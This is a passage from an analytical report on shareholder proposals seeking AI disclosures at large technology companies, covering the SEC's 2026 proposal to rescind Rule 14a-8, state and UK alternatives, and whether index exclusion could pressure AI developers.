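The companies could remove the uncertainty by publishing results for each class of share. In 2026, the Illinois state treasurer and a Schroders fund asked Meta to do this. Meta's board replied that shareholders already have the ownership figures they need to interpret the results. The proposal received 20.1 percent of the vote, or 64.7 percent without Zuckerberg's votes.

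Without Alphabet's ten-vote shares and Zuckerberg's votes at Meta, the climate request received between 22 and 23 percent at both companies. The official results were about 7 percent at each, compared with 18.4 percent at Amazon. Amazon's result needs much less correction because its founder has no extra votes. Independent shareholders at the three companies probably hold similar views on the subject.

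### Why average support has fallen

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4 percent in 2024, 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. In February 2024, 37.5 percent of votes at Apple favoured a request from the AFL-CIO, the US trade union federation, for a report on the company's use of AI and any ethical guidelines it followed. Norges Bank and Legal & General supported the request.

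The investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta and Alphabet that year to report on the risks of misinformation from generative AI. Its proposals won about 17 percent of the vote at Meta and 18 percent at Alphabet. If turnout and the founders' voting power were about the same as in 2026, that support amounted to roughly half of the independent votes at Meta and 45 percent at Alphabet.

In 2026 another investment firm, Vancity, asked Alphabet to commission an outside assessment of what more it could do about false information. The proposal received 9.3 percent support overall and about 24 percent of independent votes. Alphabet's board said one of the company's teams had carried out more than 350 exercises in 2025 to find weaknesses in its AI, but it did not say what they found. The two firms worded their requests differently, but the subjects were similar enough that the lower support suggests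 shareholders had become less willing to back this kind of proposal.

Norges Bank supported 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 in 2024, according to IPE (2026). The number fell partly because fewer proposals reached a vote, 316 compared with 472. At 2024's support rate of about 34 percent, the fund would have supported 107 proposals in 2025. The smaller number of proposals therefore explains about 53 of the 87-proposal drop, and the fund's greater selectivity explains the other 34. The fund said that proposals had declined in quality and that many were misdirected or immaterial.

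The fall in the average between 2025 and 2026 is harder to interpret. The data request received almost the same support in both years, and the Amazon request lost less than two percentage points. Other proposals pulled the average down. A new request for a report on water use and AI at Alphabet received 1.5 percent, and a proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon received 0.001 percent. Support that low may mean the proposal never appeared on most shareholders' proxy cards. The average also combines Amazon's results with those of two companies whose founders can outvote everyone else, so it can change just because one company receives more of the proposals.

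### Whether a vote against means investors do not want the data

About two-thirds of independent votes at Meta and Alphabet opposed the data request or were abstentions. The simplest explanation is that most investors don't want the report. They were willing to oppose the board on other matters, as at the same Meta meeting, where 85 percent of the votes other than Zuckerberg's supported giving every share one vote.

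The sponsor's politics may have put some investors off, but they did not decide the result. The data request was one of four proposals that conservative sponsors filed at Alphabet in 2026, and the other three received between 0.2 and 1.5 percent. The data request did better than every other proposal on that ballot except the one for equal voting rights. It received twice as much support as a data privacy request from Zevin Asset Management, a socially responsible investor. The sponsor also has little money at stake. National Legal and Policy Center's *Proxy Memorandum* (2025) states that the group owns no more than $5 million of Alphabet's shares. The same request from a large pension fund might have done better.

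Investors often reject proposals that tell the board how to do its job. Glass Lewis gives this as a reason why only 3.7 percent of votes at Alphabet favoured making the audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI, and adds that investors may worry about giving audit committees too much work. The data request is less prescriptive, because it lets the company decide what to include and how to measure its progress. However, its supporting statement is more provocative, accusing Alphabet of many "privacy and ethics violations". Shareholders who want the report but disagree with the accusations can't vote for it without appearing to endorse them.

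Existing disclosure is a better reason to vote against the proposals. An investor concerned about privacy could read Meta's description of how it uses posts and messages and decide it was enough. Someone trying to estimate copyright costs would learn little from either board's reply, but might doubt that the requested report would add much.

Many votes may also reflect a general policy of supporting the board. The largest US investors' voting policies don't mention AI, whereas many investors have long-standing policies in favour of equal voting rights. A few large managers control many of the votes. According to Meta's proxy statement, BlackRock could vote about 143 million Meta shares and FMR, the parent of Fidelity, about 128 million. If both opposed the data request, they could have raised independent support from 32.5 percent to 50 percent by switching sides.

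It may become harder to tell how managers decide their votes. Majority Action reports that JP Morgan and Wells Fargo are replacing proxy advisers with internal AI systems. Glass Lewis plans to stop offering its standard voting guidelines after the 2026 season and move clients to policies of their own.

The Microsoft vote suggests the data request is less popular than the estimates for Meta and Alphabet imply. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so the 13.4 percent vote there roughly measures independent support, and it is less than half the estimate for either of the other companies. Many of the same institutions own all three. They may trust Microsoft more with data, or they may support more proposals at companies where they cannot outvote the founders. At Meta, the proposal's backers could also cite a €1.2 billion European privacy fine in their supporting statement, which gave investors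 a specific reason for concern.

Requests linked to specific events did better at Microsoft. Shareholders voted on two human rights proposals in December 2025, after a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of the company's technology, GeekWire reported. A proposal on data operations in countries with serious human rights problems received 27.5 percent of the vote, and one on whether Microsoft's checks on human rights risks were effective received 26.3 percent. By contrast, a request for a report on censorship in generative AI received 0.7 percent.

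Both subjects are on the ballot for Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026, along with proposals on climate disclosure and on separating the roles of chair and chief executive, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026). The board opposes all four, which do not include the training data request. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says that one of the human rights requests asks Microsoft to assess whether customers, including armed forces, misuse its AI and cloud services. The request's 56 sponsors own more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, compared with $80 million for the previous year's sponsors. A good answer would give investors some safety data, but on how customers use AI rather than how the models perform in tests.

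### Votes against directors

Shareholders can also vote against the directors responsible for an issue, without anyone having to file a proposal. A director may care more about a poor result in their own election than about a non-binding request. The San Francisco and Vermont pension funds and Railpen all allow for such votes in serious cases involving AI.

The effect depends on the company's election rules. Meta's shareholders can only vote for a director or withhold their votes. At Alphabet, a director who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, and a board committee then reviews the offer. In practice, the founders' votes protect directors at both companies.

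Peggy Alford, who chairs Meta's committee on pay, nominations and governance, received 86.4 percent of the vote in 2026. *Meta AGM Results* puts her support at 56.3 percent without Zuckerberg's votes. John Elkann received 82.7 percent, or 44.6 percent without Zuckerberg's votes. At Alphabet, support for John Hennessy, who chairs the governance committee, falls from 85 percent to an estimated 53.8 percent excluding shares that carry ten votes each.

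None of these results is evidence of discontent about AI. Elkann attended at least 70 percent of his meetings but fell short of the 75 percent reached by Meta's other continuing directors, except Dana White. Alford and Hennessy lead the committees that shareholders would naturally blame for unequal voting rights. An investor protesting about training data at Meta would be more likely to oppose members of the audit and privacy committee, and would need to explain the vote separately because the ballot has no space for reasons.

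### Agreements before a vote and publication after one

A sponsor can withdraw a proposal if the company agrees to publish some or all of the requested information. The company avoids an embarrassing vote, and the sponsor gets some disclosure even if most shareholders would have rejected the request. Companies have the most reason to negotiate when they expect strong support for the proposal, so a sponsor has less leverage when a founder holds a majority of the votes.

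Voting statistics leave out withdrawn proposals, including some that were withdrawn because the company agreed to the request. The number of these is hard to know because the parties need not publish their agreement. Glass Lewis notes that sponsors withdrew three of the proposals that Amazon tried to keep off its 2025 ballot, but does not say what they received in return.

In 2021 religious investors filed a proposal asking Microsoft to examine how government customers might use its technology to violate human rights. They withdrew it after Microsoft agreed to commission an independent review, which the law firm Foley Hoag carried out. Microsoft later published the firm's assessment of the cloud and AI products it licensed to US public agencies. The investors obtained an outside analysis of AI risks without winning a vote, but they had to wait well over a year for it.

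A proposal can also influence a company after it fails. In February 2020, Apple shareholders cast about 40 percent of votes for a proposal requesting a report on the company's freedom of expression policies. Apple published a human rights policy later that year. The large vote gave it a clear reason to act, though it was also facing public criticism for removing apps in China.

The evidence from Apple's 2024 AI vote is weaker. Four months after the vote, Apple published principles for responsible AI and said it trained its models on licensed data and on public web pages collected by its own software. This covered part of what the AFL-CIO had asked for, but Apple published it when it announced new AI features, which it would have needed to explain to customers anyway.

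Dates can also rule out a connection between a proposal and a company's action. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the 2026 request for formal AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the one case in which a proposal may have influenced the company. But in their statement, the sponsors say Alphabet removed civil and human rights from its committees' formal duties that same month, and they object to the change, so they must have written the statement afterwards.

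## The right to put a request to a vote

The boards of Meta and Alphabet opposed the data request, but SEC Rule 14a-8 required both companies to print it in their proxy statements and let shareholders vote on it. The rule dates from 1942, and in September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish it.

### How Rule 14a-8 works

Suppose the pension fund wants Alphabet's shareholders to vote in 2027 on a request for a report about training data. Under the SEC's rule, it can file a proposal if it has held any of the following:

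- $2,000 of Alphabet shares for at least three years
- $15,000 of shares for at least two years
- $25,000 of shares for at least one year

The fund must also promise in writing to keep the shares until the meeting, and offer to discuss the request with the company 10 to 30 days after filing it. It may submit only one proposal per meeting, of up to 500 words. The company must receive the proposal at least 120 days before the anniversary of its last proxy statement. Alphabet filed its 2026 statement on 24 April, so its deadline for 2027 falls around Christmas. The company then pays to print the proposal and send it to every shareholder.

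A company can leave a proposal out of its proxy statement on any of 13 grounds, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). It must notify the SEC at least 80 days before it files the statement, and it has the burden of showing that the ground applies.

The most important ground for excluding AI requests from a vote is "ordinary business", which covers day-to-day management and attempts to micromanage the company. Apple used this argument against the AFL-CIO's AI proposal, but SEC staff rejected it in January 2024 and shareholders voted on the proposal the next month. A general request about training data should have a good chance of reaching a vote at an AI developer despite the same argument. A request for the exact training compute of one model might not, because the company could call it micromanagement.

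A company can also exclude a proposal that it has "substantially implemented". Once Alphabet publishes the training-content summary that the EU's AI Act requires, it could argue that it has already given shareholders most of what the fund wants.

### Filing the data request again

Another ground for exclusion stops sponsors from bringing back unpopular proposals every year. According to EIN Presswire's *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2025), it applies if shareholders voted on substantially the same subject within the past five calendar years, the latest vote was within the past three, and support at that vote was too low. The minimum support required rises with the number of earlier votes.

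The last column of the table shows what the minimum means at Meta if Zuckerberg votes against the request and turnout matches 2026.

| Votes in the past five years | Support needed at the latest vote | Support needed at Meta among votes other than Zuckerberg's |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 percent | 16 percent |
| Two | 15 percent | 48 percent |
| Three or more | 25 percent | 80 percent |

The data request received 9.9 percent of the vote at Meta in 2025, which was enough for a second attempt. In 2026 it received 10.2 percent, below the 15 percent required after two votes, so Meta can exclude it until 2030. Alphabet can do the same, since support there was 12.3 percent.

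The calculation uses the official result, so Zuckerberg's votes count in full. Nearly a third of the other votes at Meta supported the request, enough to meet even the highest threshold if his were excluded. The request would also have qualified for resubmission under the thresholds of 3, 6 and 10 percent that applied before the SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* raised them in 2020.

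A company can exclude a proposal because of earlier votes on the same subject, even if someone else filed the earlier version. If the pension fund wrote a more careful request about training data, Meta could still exclude it because of the two votes on the National Legal and Policy Center's version. Meta does not have to exclude it, and it did not try to exclude any proposals in 2026.

The data-centre request at Amazon is in a better position because it won 18.4 percent of the vote in 2026, above the 15 percent threshold. Its sponsors can file again for 2027, unless earlier climate proposals count as the same subject. After a third vote, they would need 25 percent to file again.

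### The SEC stops reviewing exclusions

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal normally asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, in which staff confirmed that they would not recommend enforcement if the company left the proposal out. *Your Vote, Their Permission* (Wilson, 2026) reports that companies requested these letters for about 40 percent of proposals and that staff granted roughly 73 percent of those requests. The company and the shareholder generally accepted the staff's answer, although either could have gone to court.

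On 17 November 2025, the staff announced that they would stop judging most of these requests, citing the large body of existing guidance and a backlog after the government shutdown. They would still consider whether a proposal was improper under state law. Otherwise, a company could get a letter of no objection by stating without qualification that it had a "reasonable basis" for excluding the proposal, as Jones Day's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process For 2026 Proxy Season* (2025) explains. On 14 August 2026, the staff stopped responding to any requests about the rule.

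The change already seems to have affected Amazon's ballot. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. SEC staff agreed on five, sponsors withdrew three, and shareholders voted on the other four. Glass Lewis reports that in 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. If each of the seven had a one-in-three chance of reaching the ballot, as in 2025, the probability that none would reach it would have been (2/3)⁷, or about 6 percent. But Amazon may have picked weaker proposals to challenge, and Glass Lewis does not say whether any of the seven concerned AI.

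The share of submitted proposals that went to a vote rose from 60 percent in 2025 to 63.5 percent in 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026), so companies in general did not rush to exclude them. But shareholders submitted 627 proposals in 2026, 19 percent fewer than the year before. Social proposals fell by about a third and environmental ones by nearly as much, while governance proposals rose by 21 percent. A&O Shearman suggests that sponsors may have avoided subjects that companies could easily exclude. If so, the share of proposals reaching a vote understates the effect, because it leaves out requests that nobody filed.

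Sponsors can still sue if a company excludes their request. Such suits had been rare for decades, but sponsors brought six in 2026. Three settled, two went essentially in the company's favour and one in the sponsor's. In one of the settlements, AT&T agreed to include a request from New York pension funds for data on the diversity of its workforce. A large pension fund can afford a lawsuit more easily than an individual who owns $2,000 of shares.

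### The proposal to abolish the rule

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to consider revising or rescinding the rule. Many investors still hoped the staff would resume their reviews. In February, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Advocates Are Fighting the Wrong Battle on Rule 14a-8* (2026) criticised investors' associations for treating the withdrawal as a "temporary aberration". On 16 September, the SEC proposed to rescind the whole rule.

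The public comment period closed on 20 November. The SEC had not held a final vote by 1 December, when McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, urged opponents to ask Congress to intervene. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2026), in *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements*, considers approval likely because Republican presidents or leaders chose all the current commissioners. Opponents would probably sue, and a court could suspend the change while it heard the case. A&O Shearman expects the 2027 meetings to take place under the existing rule, again without staff review.

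The SEC's main argument is that it lacks authority over which subjects shareholders may put to a vote. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act lets it regulate how companies and others ask shareholders for their proxies, and the SEC reads this as covering honesty and disclosure. A 1990 appeals court decision gives this reading some support. The court struck down an SEC rule protecting shareholders' voting rights because section 14(a) did not allow the SEC to decide how companies divide power.

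The SEC had taken the opposite view of Rule 14a-8 for more than 80 years. It now says that "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority" (National Law Review, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, 2026). But section 14(a) is broadly worded, allowing rules "in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The 1990 case also concerned how many votes a share carries, whereas Rule 14a-8 concerns what a company must print in a document that the SEC already regulates. An appeals court enforced an early version of the rule in 1947. Since 2024, courts have had to interpret such statutes for themselves, so neither the SEC's old view nor its new one settles the matter.

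Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, argues that state law should decide what shareholders can propose. In his view, the federal rule has held back the development of state law, and states competing for companies would write sensible rules of their own. He has a point that state law is undeveloped, since states had little reason to write detailed rules while a federal one existed. But this also means that many shareholders would have little to rely on if the federal rule were rescinded soon. Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, report fears of a "race to the bottom", in which states attract companies by making proposals harder to file.

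State law is uncertain, for example in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Delaware law allows an annual meeting to deal with any business that may "properly come before the meeting", but does not mention non-binding requests. In October 2025 Atkins suggested that such requests might not qualify, citing a paper by the Delaware lawyer Kyle Pinder. Pinder later said he was not arguing that Delaware prohibits them. Wilson, who favours a statutory right, points out that Delaware's Court of Chancery has never ruled them impermissible. No company tried to exclude a proposal on this ground in 2026.

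The SEC also argues that proposals cost more than its predecessors expected in 1942. According to McRitchie, it estimates that abolishing the rule would save companies $39.6 million a year, or about $49,000 per proposal. Ten proposals would cost a company about half a million dollars, which matters to a small manufacturer but little to Alphabet. McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. He cites research that found companies' shares rose 1.3 percent when a governance proposal passed. That is better evidence for the value of proposals on shareholder rights than of AI disclosure requests, which have not come close to passing at the largest developers.

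The SEC's remaining argument is that the rule gives leverage to sponsors with small stakes, who can file a proposal and withdraw it in return for a concession even if most shareholders do not share their aims. Microsoft's human rights review came about this way, without a vote by other shareholders. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), whose members manage about $5 trillion, regards such agreements as a benefit of the rule. CII's *Shareholder proposals rule 14a-8* adds that even a failed vote shows directors what investors think, and that diversified investors need a way to raise concerns because they cannot simply sell. The sponsors who would lose this leverage include religious investors, trade unions and conservative groups such as the National Legal and Policy Center.

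The SEC could address the problems of cost and leverage by raising the $2,000 minimum or the share of votes a proposal needs before it can be filed again. Atkins rejects this because the SEC would still be making decisions he believes belong to the states. The case for abolishing the rule rather than tightening it therefore depends mostly on the argument about the SEC's authority. Congress could settle that argument by writing the right to put a request to a vote into federal law, which both Wilson and McRitchie want.

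### A campaign at the shareholder's own expense

Without Rule 14a-8, the pension fund could still try to raise its request at Alphabet's meeting. Most large companies have advance notice bylaws, which set deadlines and conditions for bringing business to a meeting. But Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026) notes that these bylaws do not require the company to print the request in its proxy statement. The fund would have to prepare its own proxy materials, send them to other shareholders and collect their votes. The SEC points out that the internet has made this cheaper, but it would still cost far more than submitting a 500-word proposal, and the board could ignore the vote.

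Shareholders could ask companies to adopt a bylaw that preserves the current system. But the federal rule may guarantee them a vote on that request for only one more season, and boards can often change bylaws without asking shareholders.

The SEC also wants to change Rule 14a-4(c), which governs when a company can use its discretion to vote shareholders' proxies on a matter that its proxy card leaves out. Suppose the fund's campaign collects 20 million votes for its request, while shareholders with another 80 million votes return the company's card, which does not mention the request. Under the current rule, if the fund gave notice in time and contacted holders of enough shares to pass the request, the company cannot cast those 80 million votes on it. If only votes cast on the request count, it passes by 20 million to nil. Companies therefore have a strong reason to put such a request on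 their own card.

Under the proposed change, the company could vote the 80 million against the request if its proxy statement described the request and how the company intended to vote. Shareholders could prevent this for their own shares by ticking a box. If holders of 5 million votes did so, the request would lose by 75 million to 20 million, even though most of the 75 million came from people who had expressed no view. Atkins argues that the box gives shareholders a choice they lack today when a company has discretion. But many people return a proxy card without reading it closely, so the default matters. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) lists reversing the default as an alternative.

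Two other changes would make small campaigns harder. A companion proposal would end the SEC filings in which shareholders argue for or against a ballot item without collecting proxies. SEC staff have also approved, with conditions, programmes that let individual investors give a standing instruction to vote as management recommends.

### The Texas threshold

Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, offers an early example of how a state might replace the federal rule. A 2025 law allows a listed Texas company to adopt a minimum stake for shareholder proposals if it has its main office in the state or lists on a Texas exchange. Sponsors must then own at least $1 million or 3 percent of the voting shares, and hold them from six months before the meeting until it ends. They must also solicit holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power. These requirements do not apply to director nominations.

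Sponsors need to meet only one of the two ownership tests, a stake of $1 million or a stake of 3 percent. The 3 percent test is easier to meet only at companies worth less than about $33 million. At a company worth $1.5 trillion, 3 percent is $45 billion, while $1 million is less than a ten-thousandth of 1 percent.

A million dollars is 500 times the lowest federal minimum, so the test would exclude most individuals and some advocacy groups, but not a large pension fund or the coalition behind the latest human rights request at Microsoft. The Texas approach does ensure that sponsors have substantial money at stake. But a stake of that size does not make a request more useful to other investors, and an individual might notice a problem that the institutions missed.

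The duty to solicit other shareholders may be the greater obstacle for institutions. A fund that easily meets the ownership test would still have to pay for a campaign, and might decide that a non-binding vote on training data was not worth the money. While Rule 14a-8 remains in force, a Texas company that rejected a proposal from a shareholder with $25,000 of shares would have to show that failing the state's test made the proposal improper under state law. If the SEC abolishes the rule, only the Texas test would apply.

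### A statutory right in the United Kingdom

Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires a public company to circulate a resolution for its annual meeting if holders of 5 percent of the voting rights ask it to. A group of at least 100 shareholders can also require this if they hold an average of £100 each in paid-up capital. The company pays for circulation if it receives the request before the end of the financial year preceding the meeting. It can refuse a resolution that would be ineffective, defamatory, frivolous or vexatious.

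| | Rule 14a-8 | Texas option | UK Companies Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum stake | $2,000 to $25,000, depending on how long the sponsor has held it | $1 million or 3 percent | 5 percent of votes, or 100 shareholders |
| Who sends the request to shareholders | The company | The sponsor, who must solicit holders of 67 percent of votes | The company |
| Who settles disputes | Federal courts, now that SEC staff have withdrawn | State courts | Courts |
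| Who can remove the right | The SEC | The state legislature | Parliament |

Wilson compares the United States with six countries, including Germany, France and Japan, and finds that the right depends on a securities regulator only in the United States. The British right is harder to withdraw, because Parliament would have to change the law. It is also harder to use, because a small shareholder in a British company needs 99 others to file a proposal, whereas one person with $2,000 of Alphabet shares can file alone.

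The British law would not help much with AI developers, because it covers companies registered in the United Kingdom and none of the main listed developers is registered there. Railpen could use it to question a British bank about AI, but at Alphabet it has the same rights as any American shareholder.

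## Exclusion and index membership

Shareholders who lose a vote, or the right to call one, can still refuse to hold the company's shares, and index providers can leave the company out of their indexes. The pressure this puts on an AI developer depends on who excludes it and how much money follows their decisions.

### Selling, refusing to buy and leaving a company out

A pension fund can sell its shares in a developer, but the sale takes no money from the developer. The fund can also refuse to buy shares, which matters more when the developer is issuing new ones.

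An index provider can leave the developer out of a specialised index, such as one limited to companies with good sustainability ratings, but then only the funds that follow that index avoid the shares. Refusing the developer entry to a main index affects far more money. *If S&P Dow Jones rewrites its listing rules* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an estimate that about $13 trillion passively tracked the S&P 500 at the end of 2024.

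### Why an index fund can rarely sell

An index fund promises its clients the return of an index, less a small fee. Suppose an AI developer makes up 5 percent of the index and its shares gain 40 percent in a year, while the other companies' shares gain 10 percent. The index gains 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 10, or 11.5 percent. A fund that excludes the developer gains only 10 percent. If the developer's shares had fallen by 20 percent instead, that fund would have beaten the index by 1.5 percentage points, but its clients chose an index fund to avoid such bets.

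Tracking error measures how far a fund's return tends to stray from its index, and many investors set a limit on it. A manager can drop dozens of small companies without reaching the limit, but very few large ones. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has more freedom than an ordinary index fund, but its benchmark and risk limits still "define how far we can deviate from the market", according to its deputy chief executive, Trond Grande, in Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026).

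Norges Bank Investment Management estimates that ethical exclusions have reduced the return on the Norwegian fund's equity benchmark by only 0.03 percentage points a year since 2006. Excluding weapons and tobacco companies lowered returns, while excluding companies for their conduct slightly raised them.

Excluding the largest AI developers would have cost much more. According to Dagens PS's *Förslaget*, Norges Bank calculated that the fund would have earned 533 billion kroner less between 2012 and 2025 without Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. That is about $56 billion, or 2.4 percent of the fund's current value.

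A large pension fund can ask for a custom index that omits particular companies. Nell Minow, a corporate governance expert, told Roytburg that if she ran a big public fund, she would ask Vanguard and Fidelity for an index without the newly listed giants. The manager could then track the custom index exactly, but the pension fund would still bear any loss from leaving those companies out.

### How exclusion could force disclosure

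Suppose a group of investors announces that it will not own any AI developer that refuses to publish a summary of its training data. For this to make a developer publish one, four things must happen:

1. Enough investors stay away that the shares have noticeably fewer buyers.
2. The remaining investors demand a higher return, because they have to hold more of the company than they would like.
3. The resulting fall in the share price costs the company more than disclosure would.
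4. The investors buy the shares again once the company discloses.

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, modelled the same process for polluters. When green investors avoid a polluter, other investors must hold all of its shares and bear all of the risk, so they pay less for the shares. The polluter cleans up if its higher cost of capital outweighs the cost of cleaning up. With parameters they considered realistic, they found that green investors would need to make up more than 20 percent of all investors before any polluter reformed. Evidence at the time suggested that their share was at most 10 percent.

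Publishing a document can be much cheaper than rebuilding a factory, so fewer investors might be enough to obtain it. Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, show that the change in a company's cost of capital depends mainly on three quantities: the share of capital that excludes, the share of the market it excludes, and how closely the excluded shares move with the rest. In the standard model of share prices, and if the excluded shares are about as volatile as the market, the relationship is:

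Increase in required return = P × D × (1 − ρ²) × E ÷ (1 − E)

P is the extra return investors require for holding stocks rather than safe government debt. D is the excluded companies' share of the stock market's value, ρ is the correlation between their returns and other companies' returns, and E is the share of capital held by investors who exclude them.

If investors with a fifth of all capital exclude certain companies, the remaining investors must hold 25 percent more of those companies' shares than before. The increase is E ÷ (1 − E), where E is the fraction of capital that excludes them. The remaining investors can absorb this easily if the excluded companies are a small part of the market. They can also offset some of the extra risk by holding less of other companies whose shares move in the same way. If the excluded shares were perfectly correlated with those other shares, exclusion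 would have no effect.

Suppose the excluded AI developers make up 10 percent of the market, the correlation is 0.8, P is 5 percentage points and investors with 5 percent of all capital exclude them. The required return increases by 5 × 0.10 × 0.36 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95), or about 0.009 percentage points. The table applies this to the developer from the earlier cost-of-equity example, which is expected to earn $60 billion a year and is worth $750 billion at a required return of 8 percent.

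| Share of capital that excludes | Increase in required return | Fall in the developer's value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.009 points | $0.9 billion |
| 20 percent | 0.045 points | $4.2 billion |
| 50 percent | 0.18 points | $16.5 billion |
| 80 percent | 0.72 points | $61.9 billion |

If publishing the summary would lead to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, the size of Anthropic's in 2025, investors with about 8 percent of all capital would have to exclude the developer to make publishing financially worthwhile. If it would lead to $10 billion of claims, they would need about 38 percent. Exclusion is therefore least likely to obtain the information that would expose a company to the largest claims. A company might gain by publishing something that costs only staff time, but its managers would struggle to notice a loss of $0.9 billion when the company's value changes by more than that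 on most days.

Berk and van Binsbergen also compared US companies inside and outside a leading socially responsible index and detected no difference in their cost of capital. They conclude that investors who want to change companies should own them and use their votes.

### Replies to the small-effect argument

The effect on AI developers could be larger than the table shows. If their shares were twice as volatile as the market, with the same correlation, each increase in required return would be four times as large. The model also assumes that other investors readily buy more when a price falls. Index funds do not, because they hold each company in proportion to its weight in the index. The price might therefore have to fall further to attract enough buyers.

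*Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior* (2023) cites Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, who argue against pure divestment because a company that investors will never buy gains nothing by improving. In their view, investors do better to hold the companies in an objectionable industry that take corrective action. For AI, this would mean owning the developers that publish a summary and avoiding the others.

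There is some evidence that investors influence a company more by keeping its shares than by selling them. *Divestment and Engagement* (2024) examines US public pension funds, which it classifies as green or not according to the party that controlled them. Elections changed control of some funds for reasons unrelated to the companies in their portfolios, which helps to separate cause from effect. Companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions when green funds owned more of their shares. Engagement takes staff and expertise, but a fund that sells gives up its vote, and Berk and van Binsbergen point out that the buyer will probably care less about the issue than the seller did.

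### What happened to companies that Norway excluded

The Norwegian fund's exclusions allow a direct test of the effects of exclusion, because the fund announces them and other institutions avoid many of the same companies. *The stock market and corporate consequences of the ethical exclusions* (Berle, He and Ødegaard, 2025) studies the 189 companies the fund excluded between 2004 and 2021. The fund excluded about two-thirds of them for their products, such as coal, tobacco and certain weapons, and the rest for their conduct.

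The excluded shares earned about 5 percentage points a year more than standard models predict. The argument for exclusion requires a higher return like this, but Berle and colleagues found no evidence that the fund's decisions caused it. If they had, share prices should have fallen and stayed down. Instead, prices fell for one day and then recovered.

Only 14 percent of the companies changed enough for the fund to lift the exclusion. They may have been the ones that could fix the problem cheaply or most needed capital, since their revenue later grew faster. For example, the fund excluded the British oil company Cairn Energy and its US counterpart Kosmos Energy in 2016 for exploring off Western Sahara and readmitted them once they had stopped, according to Offshore Engineer's *Norway Revokes Cairn, Kosmos Investment Exclusions*.

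Other studies disagree about how long the fall in price lasts. *Corporate Ethical Behaviours and Equity Value* (Atta-Darkua, 2017) found that companies lost an average of $65 million in value around the announcement and regained it within two weeks. Al Ayoubi and Enjolras (2021) examined 149 exclusions and found a permanent fall among companies excluded for their conduct. Even a permanent fall need not come from losing a buyer, because the fund's ethics council published detailed reasons for its recommendations and investors may have been reacting to those reasons.

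### The 2026 dispute over fast entry

Index providers normally make a newly listed company wait before it can join a main index. In 2026, several shortened the wait or relaxed other conditions for very large companies, as SpaceX and Anthropic were preparing to list.

Nasdaq was the first to change its entry rules. Since 1 May, it has ranked a newly listed company by market value on its seventh trading day, and the company can join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days if it would be among the index's 40 largest members. At the end of February, the 40th-largest member was worth $113 billion, according to Morningstar's *The SpaceX IPO*. FTSE Russell followed in late May with a five-trading-day wait for its US indexes. CRSP, whose indexes Vanguard's largest funds follow, already admitted new companies after five days, but it relaxed its requirement for the float, the portion of shares that the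 public can trade.

S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) began a consultation on 30 April about similar exceptions for what it called MegaCaps, companies at least as large as the 100th largest in its broadest US index. It proposed to cut the S&P 500's waiting period from 12 months to six and to exempt these companies from its float and profit tests. On 4 June it rejected all three changes, saying that it should not grant exceptions "solely based on market capitalization". It did relax the float requirement for two broad indexes, the S&P Total Market Index and the Dow Jones US Total Stock Market Index.

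| Index | Wait for a very large new company | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | New fast-entry rule |
| Russell US indexes | Five trading days | New fast-entry rule |
| CRSP US indexes | Five trading days | Looser float test |
| S&P 500 | 12 months | None |

S&P's decision not to change its rules keeps SpaceX out of the S&P 500 until at least June 2027 and Anthropic out until at least November 2027. To join, each company must also have made a profit over the previous four quarters combined and in the latest one. At least 10 percent of each company's shares must be available to the public, but SpaceX planned to sell fewer than 5 percent in its IPO, according to Axios' *Surprise! S&P will not change its rules to get SpaceX in early*.

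A week after S&P's decision, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), wrote to S&P, Morningstar, FTSE Russell and Nasdaq. She asked whether they had changed or considered changing their rules because of lobbying by SpaceX or other technology companies, and whether they would apply the same waiting period, float and profit requirements to every new company. She asked about governance and valuation, but not about AI compute, training data or safety.

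Existing shareholders gain from fast entry because index funds must buy at any price. Goldman Sachs estimated that Nasdaq's rule could lead to as much as $60 billion of such purchases, according to Roytburg. Warren objected that SpaceX insiders could sell to these funds at an inflated price. She also saw a conflict of interest at Nasdaq, which earns money from both listings and indexes. Musk had reportedly made early entry to the Nasdaq-100 a condition of listing on Nasdaq.

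Index investors may gain too, since a fund meant to represent the market does so poorly if it omits one of the largest companies. Tesla traded for more than ten years before it met the S&P 500's profit test in 2020, and funds that tracked the index missed most of its rise. But SpaceX's shares rose sharply after its IPO and then fell sharply, the kind of early volatility that a waiting period is meant to avoid.

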